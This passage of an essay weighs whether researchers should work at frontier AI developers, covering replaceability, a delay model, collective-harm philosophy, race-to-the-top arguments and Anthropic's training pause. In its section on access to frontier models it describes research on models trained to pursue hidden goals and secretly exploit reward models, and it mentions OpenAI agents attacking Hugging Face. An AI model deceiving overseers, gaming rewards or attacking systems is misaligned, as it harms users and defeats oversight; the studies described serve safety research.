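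His other reason is that people copy one another's moral behaviour. A researcher who abstains may lead others to abstain, and the attitude that somebody will do it anyway also spreads. The studies he cites come from settings quite unlike AI laboratories. In one, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) found that volunteers promoting solar power in American towns recruited 63 per cent more households if they had installed panels themselves. Those households save on electricity bills, but a researcher who follows a colleague in resigning gives up a salary.

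Hagendorff would restrict only specific applied work. He thinks restricting foundational machine learning research is misguided because its uses are so varied. He also assumes that some people will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible. A pretraining researcher can use his correction of the "someone else will" argument, but not his conclusion about what to restrict.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has taught a course on ethics at Cambridge since 2016, discusses the same sentence in the course's published notes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) mentions Coxon, a Cambridge mathematics graduate, as someone who faced this kind of choice. Chiodo mainly argues that few people have advanced mathematical training, so a few refusals can stop a project. Technical work is also hard to hand over, and close to impossible if nobody from the old team stays to explain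 it. Even if an employer finds a substitute, the search takes time, and the new person may be slower or make more mistakes.

A delay is sometimes as good as prevention. Chiodo's examples include a software vulnerability that attackers can exploit only until someone fixes it, and a surveillance project that loses its purpose when the political leadership changes. Advanced AI will not lose its value this way, but a delay could still matter if it gave a government time to pass a law or safety researchers time to finish a method.

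Chiodo also argues that "If you don't do it, someone else will" amounts in logic to saying that you will do the task if everybody else refuses, which is absurd. The argument works if the sentence means only that at least one person will do the task, and it usefully exposes the assumption that the task is certain to get done. But an employer who says it is usually predicting what would happen after a refusal, and philosophers generally hold that such a prediction doesn't imply its reversed form. A researcher's colleague might step in if she refused, even if she would not step in were every colleague to refuse. The practical points about scarce skills and slow handovers don't depend on this argument.

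These points apply better to some jobs at a frontier developer than to others. Few people have run a very large training run, and the companies keep much of what those people know secret. But the companies are rich and famous, so they attract many applicants, and AI agents that can read and explain code probably make handovers easier than they were when Chiodo began teaching. If one researcher doesn't do the work, someone else might, probably later and less well, though how much later is uncertain.

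### From five hours to 38 minutes

This example uses illustrative numbers to give a sense of scale. Suppose that 5,000 equally productive people do all the world's frontier capabilities research, and that if they all keep working, AI will reach some dangerous level of capability in exactly three years. Suppose also that every 1 per cent of labour lost slows progress by 0.4 per cent, and that when someone leaves, the field never replaces 30 per cent of the lost labour.

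If progress depended on labour alone and nobody filled her place, her leaving would lengthen the three-year path by one part in 5,000, or 5.3 hours. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and her colleagues can use her chips after she leaves. Losing 1 per cent of labour therefore slows progress by only 0.4 per cent, which reduces the delay to 2.1 hours. Replacement makes up for 70 per cent of that delay, leaving about 38 minutes.

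| Who leaves | Labour lost at first | Labour lost after replacement | Slowdown | Delay over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average researcher | 0.02% | 0.006% | 0.0024% | 38 minutes |
| One researcher 100 times as productive | 2% | 0.6% | 0.24% | 2.6 days |
| 1,000 average researchers | 20% | 6% | 2.4% | 26 days |

An average researcher who gives up three years of work on AI therefore delays it by 38 minutes. For a researcher weighing a particular job, whether that delay could justify giving up a career depends on how much risk it removes.

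The 26-day figure is probably too low on these assumptions, because it is calculated as if the field could replace a thousand people as easily as one, when qualified candidates would run short. If employers could replace none of the thousand, the delay would be about 88 days. For comparison, Amodei calls Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "substantial" in the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, but that delay affects only one company's model, while the one in this example would affect the whole field.

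Of the example's inputs, the effect of losing labour has the most direct published estimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* models the speed of AI research as labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. A 1 per cent fall in labour would then slow AI progress by about 0.37 per cent (two thirds of 0.55), close to the 0.4 in the example. The paper describes exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which gives a range of 0.2 to 0.47 per cent.

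These exponents are one informed person's judgement, and they describe a company whose staff all work faster. Redwood Research considers faster staff much more useful than proportionally more staff, because some research steps must happen in sequence and extra people cannot shorten them. By the same reasoning, losing some staff should hurt less than having everyone work more slowly, so 0.4 may be too high for the departure of an ordinary researcher.

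The share of a departing researcher's work that the field never replaces is much harder to estimate. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the increase in American research spending went to higher pay, because the number of scientists grew so little in response. If the supply of AI researchers is as slow to grow, that share could be well above 30 per cent over three years. But AI companies can recruit from physics, software and finance all over the world, so their supply of labour is more elastic than a whole country's supply of scientists.

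Studies of eminent scientists' deaths offer another kind of evidence, because a death removes someone from a field without warning. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues examined 112 leading life scientists who died while still active and found that their co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and others found that people who had never worked with the dead scientist then published about 8 per cent more in that scientist's field, often with highly cited results. Close colleagues can suffer a lasting loss when a leading researcher is gone, while outsiders make up for it, sometimes with ideas the leader might have discouraged. This suggests that a researcher who leaves a frontier developer may set back her company much more than the field.

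The assumption of equal productivity is false. Alfred Lotka counted scientific papers in 1926 and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*², so for every hundred people who had written one paper, about one had written ten. Papers are a crude measure of progress, but the companies' pay offers suggest a similar imbalance. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Part of such an offer is for depriving a rival of the person, so it overstates that person's value to the field as a whole.

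A researcher 100 times as productive as the average is also harder to replace, almost by definition. If the field replaced none of her work, the delay in the example would be 8.8 days instead of 2.6. But the history of independent discoveries suggests that others would soon find many of her ideas.

Someone who doubts that individuals have much influence might assume that losing 1 per cent of labour slows progress by 0.2 per cent and that a tenth of the resulting delay lasts. On those assumptions, an average researcher who leaves delays progress by about six minutes. With 0.47 per cent and 80 per cent instead, the delay is two hours. The number of researchers matters as much as either input, because each delay would be a quarter as long if there were 20,000 researchers rather than 5,000. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of their employees affect the pace.

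### When AI does part of the research

The example also assumes that people do all the research, which is no longer true. Anthropic's staff now direct AI systems that write most of the company's code. The share was more than 80 per cent by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had between 2021 and 2024.

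More code does not mean proportionally more research. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He warns that others at METR disagree with his modelling, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

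METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A small team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees and saw test results for unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

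The estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. The index measures tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

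Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times its unaided level, on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

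Redwood's formula allows a rough comparison of these figures. If AI is responsible for 80 per cent of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which would require staff to work about four times as fast. A twelvefold speed-up would nearly triple the pace, which is at the very top of METR's range. Before METR's study, Redwood had guessed that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made Anthropic's staff only about 1.55 times as fast.

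AI's effect on one researcher's influence depends on whether it multiplies her work or substitutes for it. Suppose AI doubles the pace everywhere, so the three-year path takes 18 months. If it makes every researcher more productive in the same proportion, she still supplies one part in 5,000 of the labour, and her departure delays the path by 19 minutes. That is half the earlier delay but the same amount of lost progress, because research is moving twice as fast. If AI instead works independently and adds as much labour as 15,000 more researchers, she supplies only one part in 20,000, and the delay is about five minutes. The company can also assign agents to the work she leaves, so it may replace more than 70 per cent of her lost contribution.

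Automation could also make some people harder to replace, even as most of their colleagues come to matter less. If AI took over everything except choosing which experiments to run, and 500 people made those choices, their judgement might become the scarce input. Each would then supply one part in 500 of it, and one departure would delay the 18-month path by about three hours.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI still mostly increases what human researchers can do. Staff told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, endorsed many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*,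 2026). Anthropic says that deciding which problems are worth working on is the job of its most senior people. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to data that attributed progress to specific members of staff. Those data could show how unequal researchers' contributions are, but the public hasn't seen them.

One researcher's influence over the pace may not last. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 2015 article on replaceability and extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI system that can do AI research by March 2028. If human labour affects only the first of the three years in the original example, an average departure delays the path by about 13 minutes instead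 of 38. The delay would persist after AI took over, because the automated research would begin 13 minutes later. A researcher who expects full automation soon would therefore expect to have more influence over the pace now than in a few years.

### Contributions too small to notice

Someone might accept the figure of 38 minutes and still conclude that it makes no practical difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans, and each has obviously harmed somebody. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, though the villagers go as hungry as before.

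Glover answers with a *principle of divisibility*. When it takes 100 acts to produce a harm that anyone can detect, each act causes a hundredth of that harm. The bandits have divided the damage differently without reducing it. The principle is a good reply to an AI researcher who says her share of the work is too small to count, but it doesn't answer one who says somebody else would do her share. The villagers would be just as hungry if a reserve bandit replaced one who stayed at home.

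Many group effects come in steps. If one person leaves a company, a training run will probably still begin on the planned day rather than 38 minutes late, but there is a small chance that her absence makes the team miss the date and lose a week. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens farmers kill, but every 25th triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which purchase hers will be has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so her expected effect is one death, the same as if every purchase counted separately.

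More generally, if it takes *T* acts to trigger a harm of size *H*, and each person is equally likely to trigger it, the expected harm of one act is *H*/*T*. In the AI example, an expected delay of 38 minutes could be about a 1-in-270 chance of delaying a training run by a week. On Kagan's view, the researcher should take that chance as seriously as a certain delay of 38 minutes.

Mark Budolfson objects, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), that this calculation often overstates one person's expected effect. Real supply chains contain waste and spare stock that absorb small changes. Suppose a butcher reduces his order only if monthly sales fall by 100, and sales normally vary by about ten. One customer who gives up chicken then has close to no chance of changing the order, rather than a 1/100 chance, because sales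 are almost never near the point where one purchase would make a difference. The average effect of all customers is therefore a poor guide to the effect of one.

Frontier developers have slack of this sort too. If a training run cannot begin until a new data centre opens in March, a team that would have been ready in January can lose several people without delaying the run. Researchers often know enough about their own projects to judge this. A researcher whose part is months ahead of schedule should expect leaving to cause much less delay than average, and one whose unfinished work is holding up everybody else should expect it to cause much more. Budolfson's objection is therefore a reason to replace the 38 minutes with a better estimate for the particular job, which may be higher or lower.

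There is also a limit to how many departures a team can absorb without slowing down. If 1,000 departures would delay AI by 26 days, the average is 38 minutes each, but if the first few hundred cause no delay, the later ones must average more. A researcher may therefore cause less delay than average by leaving while everyone else stays, and more by leaving a team that is already short-handed. This is one reason coordinated departures could have a different effect from the same number of separate ones.

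Kagan also believed that every case of collective harm is like the butcher's orders, in that some act makes a difference. Julia Nefsky disputed this in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Suppose a thousand people each increase an electric current through a victim by an amount too small to feel, until he is in agony. Kagan thinks that at some step the victim must begin to feel worse. Nefsky replies that he has not shown this. "In pain" is a vague term, like "heap", and a pile of sand can become a heap without any one grain making it one. If no step makes a difference, no one has a chance of performing a triggering act, and the expected-effect calculation, which depends on that chance, cannot be applied.

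Her objection has less force against the delay itself than against what might follow from it. A thousand delays of 38 minutes add up to about 26 days, even if nobody notices any one of them. But whether safety researchers have had "enough" time, or a company has become "careful" enough, is vague, much as pain is, and perhaps no single departure determines the answer.

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. This requires that the result might still fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act that way. A vote for a candidate who wins by thousands can help if her victory was not already certain, but pouring water into a tank that is bound to fill anyway does not. A researcher who stops doing capabilities research could likewise help to slow AI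 without changing the date by herself, provided that a slowdown is still possible and might fail because too few people stop. Nefsky's account gives her a reason to stop that does not depend on the 38 minutes, but it does not establish how strong that reason is or how much salary and influence she should give up for it.

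## How taking part could make AI safer

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer would cause a small delay. The shaping argument, the stronger version of premise 2, holds that she can do more good by staying. This might happen in at least four ways. Some safety research may be possible only with the strongest models. Competitors may copy a careful company's practices. A company that is ahead may use its lead to slow down. And people on the inside may influence laws, or what their company does in an emergency. These depend on different assumptions, so one can fail while another works. Which of them applies to a person also depends on her job. A safety researcher benefits directly from access to strong models, but only a few executives can decide to give up a lead.

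### Research that needs the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the best-known statement of the argument from access. The company wrote that it exists largely because safety researchers need to work on frontier models, inside an institution that can build them and also puts safety first. It conceded that preferring experiments doesn't by itself require frontier models, since researchers might have been able to learn enough from small ones.

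Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking that safety research requires large models. The worst problems may arise only in systems close to human ability, for example when a model becomes capable of deceiving people. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides of a question in front of a judge. Researchers also need to see how a method's reliability changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

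Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. If it is easy, little depends on what Anthropic does. If it is hard but solvable, research on frontier models might prevent a catastrophe. If nobody can solve it, Anthropic saw its task as collecting the evidence and raising the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI. Access to frontier models would therefore be useful even to a pessimist, provided the company was willing to publish findings that its own products were dangerous.

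A 2023 Vox profile of Anthropic describes the kind of experiment the company had in mind. Hubinger was planning to train a version of Claude with a public goal and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him that the deception might disappear because deceiving people is inefficient. Neither man could settle the question by argument. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that some deception deliberately trained into a model survives standard safety training. Kaplan told Vox that a lack of experiments on frontier models was holding safety research back. The reporter remarked that a company raising billions of dollars had an obvious interest in believing this.

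This way of making AI safer justifies taking part only if the problem being studied is absent or much less clear in weaker models, and people outside the companies cannot study it. Whether outsiders can study it depends on the kind of access they need.

| Access | What researchers can do with it | How outsiders can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a model | Test its behaviour | Freely after release, by invitation before |
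| A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Examine its internal workings and retrain it | Freely for open-weight models, which trailed the best by about three months in late 2025 |
| The training process and unreleased models | Find out where bad behaviour begins and change it | Only with the developer's permission |

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much the kind of access matters in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers. The researchers trained a model to secretly aim for high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed flaws, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate where it does not belong. Four teams that did not know the aim then tried to find it. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded,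 while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

A safety researcher with an ordinary customer's access would have been in the same position as the team that failed. But the experiment didn't require the most capable model. Later in 2025, researchers rebuilt the deceptive model from a version of Llama, whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can now repeat much of the work.

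Other findings do depend on one company's confidential information. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving drew on internal data and interviews with staff, which no open model could have supplied. Yet METR is an outside organisation, and it got access because Anthropic invited it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI likewise invited outside investigators after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has also given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before customers could buy it, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

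The main weakness of the argument from access is that a developer can give safety researchers access to its models without employing them. If models a few months old are good enough for most experiments, safety research does not even need a careful company at the frontier. Insiders still have two advantages. Outsiders have access only as long as the developer allows it, and the developer decides what they may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Insiders can also get a new method into the next model. Anthropic gave this as a further reason to build frontier systems, since a safety technique protects people only once a developer uses it.

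The case for a safety researcher to join is strongest when her work concerns the training process itself. An engineer who makes models more capable helps safety indirectly, by giving her colleagues an up-to-date model to study. If a few months' lag would barely hinder their research, she adds little to safety this way.

### Practices that competitors copy

Even excellent safety research at one company does not make other companies' models safer unless they adopt it. Amodei's answer is a *race to the top*, which he describes in the September essay as getting AI companies to compete on safety. In such a race, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and profitable, and market pressure then pushes the others to copy it. He stresses in November that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

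Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some good practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". He has sometimes seen customers and the media create similar pressure. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without anyone directing it, which he says leads people to underestimate it.

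The mechanism is plausible, since losing even a few researchers can hurt a frontier developer badly. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection. He does not name any X or describe what a rival did about it, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly likes the practice but sees a further problem. Candidates know that Anthropic selects for cultural fit, so some may mention X to please it, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about X.

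Safety frameworks offer better evidence because outsiders can check when they were published. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will require if it finds them. In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it would soon commit publicly not to build models above some level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. It published those commitments that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve that had done so. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to have such frameworks.

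The order of events fits Amodei's account, but other people were also pushing for such policies. The organisation that became METR had helped to develop the idea and was urging all the developers to adopt it. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI also had employees who worried about catastrophic risk, and it might have written a framework without Anthropic's example. Anthropic's policy probably led the other developers to adopt theirs some months earlier and gave them a template to copy. That template was also weaker than it first looked, since several developers, including Anthropic, later loosened their commitments.

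The clearest case of one company matching another came in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations such as METR who have continuing, employee-like access to a company. He wants them to check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Within days Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. By the end of November Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading developers, had by then recommended similar steps for the industry.

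OpenAI had other reasons to agree, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. But Altman was responding quickly to a competitor's specific proposal, as one would expect in a race to the top. It is less certain that companies will adopt the substance as well as the name. Mowshowitz called the commitments excellent but reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets.

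Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can run its race to the top on safety, and this draws its competitors into both races. They may copy its safety practices, but they also try to keep up with its models. That would be worthwhile if the practices were good enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks they are "still woefully inadequate" and that the world would remain in great danger even if every developer reached Anthropic's standard.

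How damaging this is depends on the kind of risk. Partial safeguards are worth having against misuse. If every company blocked nine in ten requests for help with biological weapons, would-be attackers would have a harder time. Against an uncontrollable superintelligence, they may be no more use than a bridge built to half the necessary strength. Amodei believes that careful choices by builders and governments can make the risks "very small". Hubinger admits that nobody yet has a plan to align superintelligence, which suggests that present standards are far from making the risks that small. Those standards may still lead to better ones, and it is easier to strengthen an evaluator's access than to establish it. But most of that benefit would come later, and the competition is already under way.

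Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but he concedes that its lead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that this "race to the top" still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens it as a reason for building the strongest model. A company that stayed a little behind would lose some influence over standards but would also accelerate the field less, and Amodei doesn't explain how he weighs these effects.

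### Spending a lead on caution

A company that is ahead can pause development and still be ahead when it resumes. If a careful developer holds the lead at the most dangerous stage, it can use a pause of weeks or months to test its model and fix the problems it finds, whereas a careless one would keep going. This requires the careful developer to have a lead, be willing to give up some of it, and have something useful to do with the time.

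In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post sharing Amodei's November essay, a reader called RogerDearnaley suggested how Anthropic might see its odds. If AI had an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic building it quickly, but a 60 per cent chance with a competitor building it, Anthropic would be making a bad bet by stopping alone.

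The same figures can show how much a careful company helps, and when it does more harm than good. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, its presence raises the chance of a good outcome by a third of 20 percentage points, or 6.7 points. But if its presence also makes everybody hurry, the chance of a good outcome may fall whoever wins. If it falls by more than 6.7 points, the world would be safer without Anthropic. In general, a careful company's presence changes the chance of a good outcome by *qa* minus the reduction caused by added haste, where *q* is the company's probability of finishing first and *a* is the improvement if it does. Nobody has measured *q*, *a* or the effect of the added haste.

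The November measures are the most concrete evidence of a company using some of its lead to improve safety. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

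The staff transfers probably help safety more than they slow capabilities work. Under the earlier assumptions for a field of 5,000 researchers, losing 100 average researchers for three years delays AI by less than three days. The same 100 people could make a large difference to safety teams, which are much smaller.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes the delay as a major sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes his account of one case, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and by his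 estimate gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company can still use a model internally while withholding it from customers, so that delay may have slowed Anthropic's sales more than its research.

The November delay also sets progress back by less than six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research at Anthropic has continued and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Investors gave no sign of alarm, and WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the newly listed shares at that day's close, so we can't infer from the rise what the market thought of the delay.

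Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the pause is real. A LessWrong reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The blog Tech Trenches similarly complains that only Anthropic knows the original date, the new date and what would count as ready. It still concludes that the company delayed something, because Anthropic told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also shows that the decision was at least a month old when Amodei announced it. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

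The 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successors has drawn harsher criticism. The wait covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic may use the model for safety and security work as soon as it clears the model for internal use. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who in his view has to stop. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, which he already thought far too fast, but he revised this to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure.

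Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. If the law required the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, the total would be 12 to 18 months, within the range of the extra "year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models can continue capabilities research during each wait. The comparison suggests that the rule could matter if the wait were several times longer and applied to everyone, but that in its present form it is mostly a trial. Amodei calls it an experiment and a small first step.

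A company whose competitors are three months behind can slow down for only three months before one of them overtakes it, and Amodei wants a year or more. This is why he says that voluntary measures are not enough and asks for laws. A delay by one company may be less valuable for the time it gains than for showing that a developer can slow down and survive. So far the response has been mixed. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different kind of proposal, for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News.

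It is also unclear whether a company would choose a delay that seriously harmed its business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some legal protection from shareholders who want only profit. When Vox profiled it, the company was setting up a trust, run by people with no financial stake, that would eventually elect three of its five directors. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic observed that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust. Carlsmith himself is "wary of impact stories that rely on" Anthropic doing the right thing when that would significantly harm its business, and especially when it would cripple it. The six-week delay set the company back but did not threaten it, so it is only modest evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant falling behind for good.

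### Laws and decisions at critical moments

People inside the companies may also influence governments. Legislators have trouble judging technical warnings, and a warning is more believable when it comes from someone who understands the technology and would lose money if the government acted on it. Anthropic includes policy in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, alongside security, safeguards and alignment, and aims to propose how governments can manage the risks across the industry. The laws Amodei outlined in November would make developers assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Regulators could then block the model's training as well as its release, Mathur reports. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed.

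It is much harder to show that such advocacy changes laws. Anthropic endorsed California's bill on safety frameworks, SB 53, three weeks before the governor signed it in September 2025. The endorsement may have helped, since it undercut the claim that no developer could accept the bill, but the legislature had already written and largely negotiated it. A company can also use its influence to either strengthen or weaken a law, and its staff do not control which. In 2024, Anthropic asked for changes that narrowed a stricter bill, SB 1047, before giving it qualified support, and the governor vetoed it.

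A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay wrote that many Anthropic employees seem to agree with Carlsmith about the danger, yet their beliefs don't appear to guide the company's official lobbying. The commenter suggested that employees ask the policy team what it tells politicians and press it to say more. If that works, a worried employee does some good by being at the company. If employees keep quiet or the policy team ignores them, their views don't affect the law, and their names may help the company look more cautious than it is.

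The other kind of influence applies when a company must decide quickly whether to train, use or shut down a dangerous model. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has explained what he would do if he ran an AI company. He was speaking only for himself, in an interview that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay. He would pause if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, rather than stop at a set level of capability. If the model only *might* want to, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments and rivals that the danger was real, or they might laugh at it and carry on.

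On this account, whether the company stops depends on a political judgement made under great uncertainty, and the people who make it could matter a lot. Relying on their judgement is also a weakness, because nothing obliges the company to stop. The argument is weaker for junior employees, who may learn of the decision only afterwards. The chance to influence the decision justifies taking a job only if the person is likely to have a say in it, to judge better than whoever would otherwise be there, and to be willing to speak up after years of working with colleagues who want to continue.

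### One person's reasons

Carlsmith's November 2025 essay gives the fullest account of joining a frontier developer in the hope of making AI safer. He thought that helping to write the document that specifies Claude's character and behaviour might be the most useful thing he could do, but he wasn't confident and wanted to find out by trying. He also hoped to see up close how frontier development works.

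Carlsmith considers the objection that improving a model's written instructions would accomplish little, because most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions. He has some sympathy for this, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while following badly written instructions, like King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. The line between obeying and disobeying may be unclear in ways that matter, and the instructions also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

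He thinks Anthropic is good for the world on balance. He argues that frontier developers are unusually well placed to do things such as researching the safety of their own models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting the right regulations, and that Anthropic is more likely than most to do them. He thinks this outweighs its contribution to the race. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that this comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which might be safety work elsewhere. He doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic is good on balance, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

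His reservations could be used to argue for staying away. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself causes the disaster or plays an important role in it. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he has come up with amounts to getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem, and he calls it "nowhere near good enough". He does not believe the benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it, and he thinks the only workable justification is that somebody else might build it anyway.

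Carlsmith's case for staying in the race, unlike Amodei's, depends on the inevitability argument. If governments could reliably stop everyone, he would want them to stop Anthropic too, until researchers understood far better how to build superintelligence safely. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own today, because some of its competitors say they would carry on. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

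He also took steps to keep his independence. He and Anthropic agreed that it would approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that losing that freedom in practice would be a strong reason to leave. Owning shares in the company was a harder problem. A reader asked why someone who helps evaluate Claude's character should own them, since he might one day have to recommend something that would lower their value. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security.

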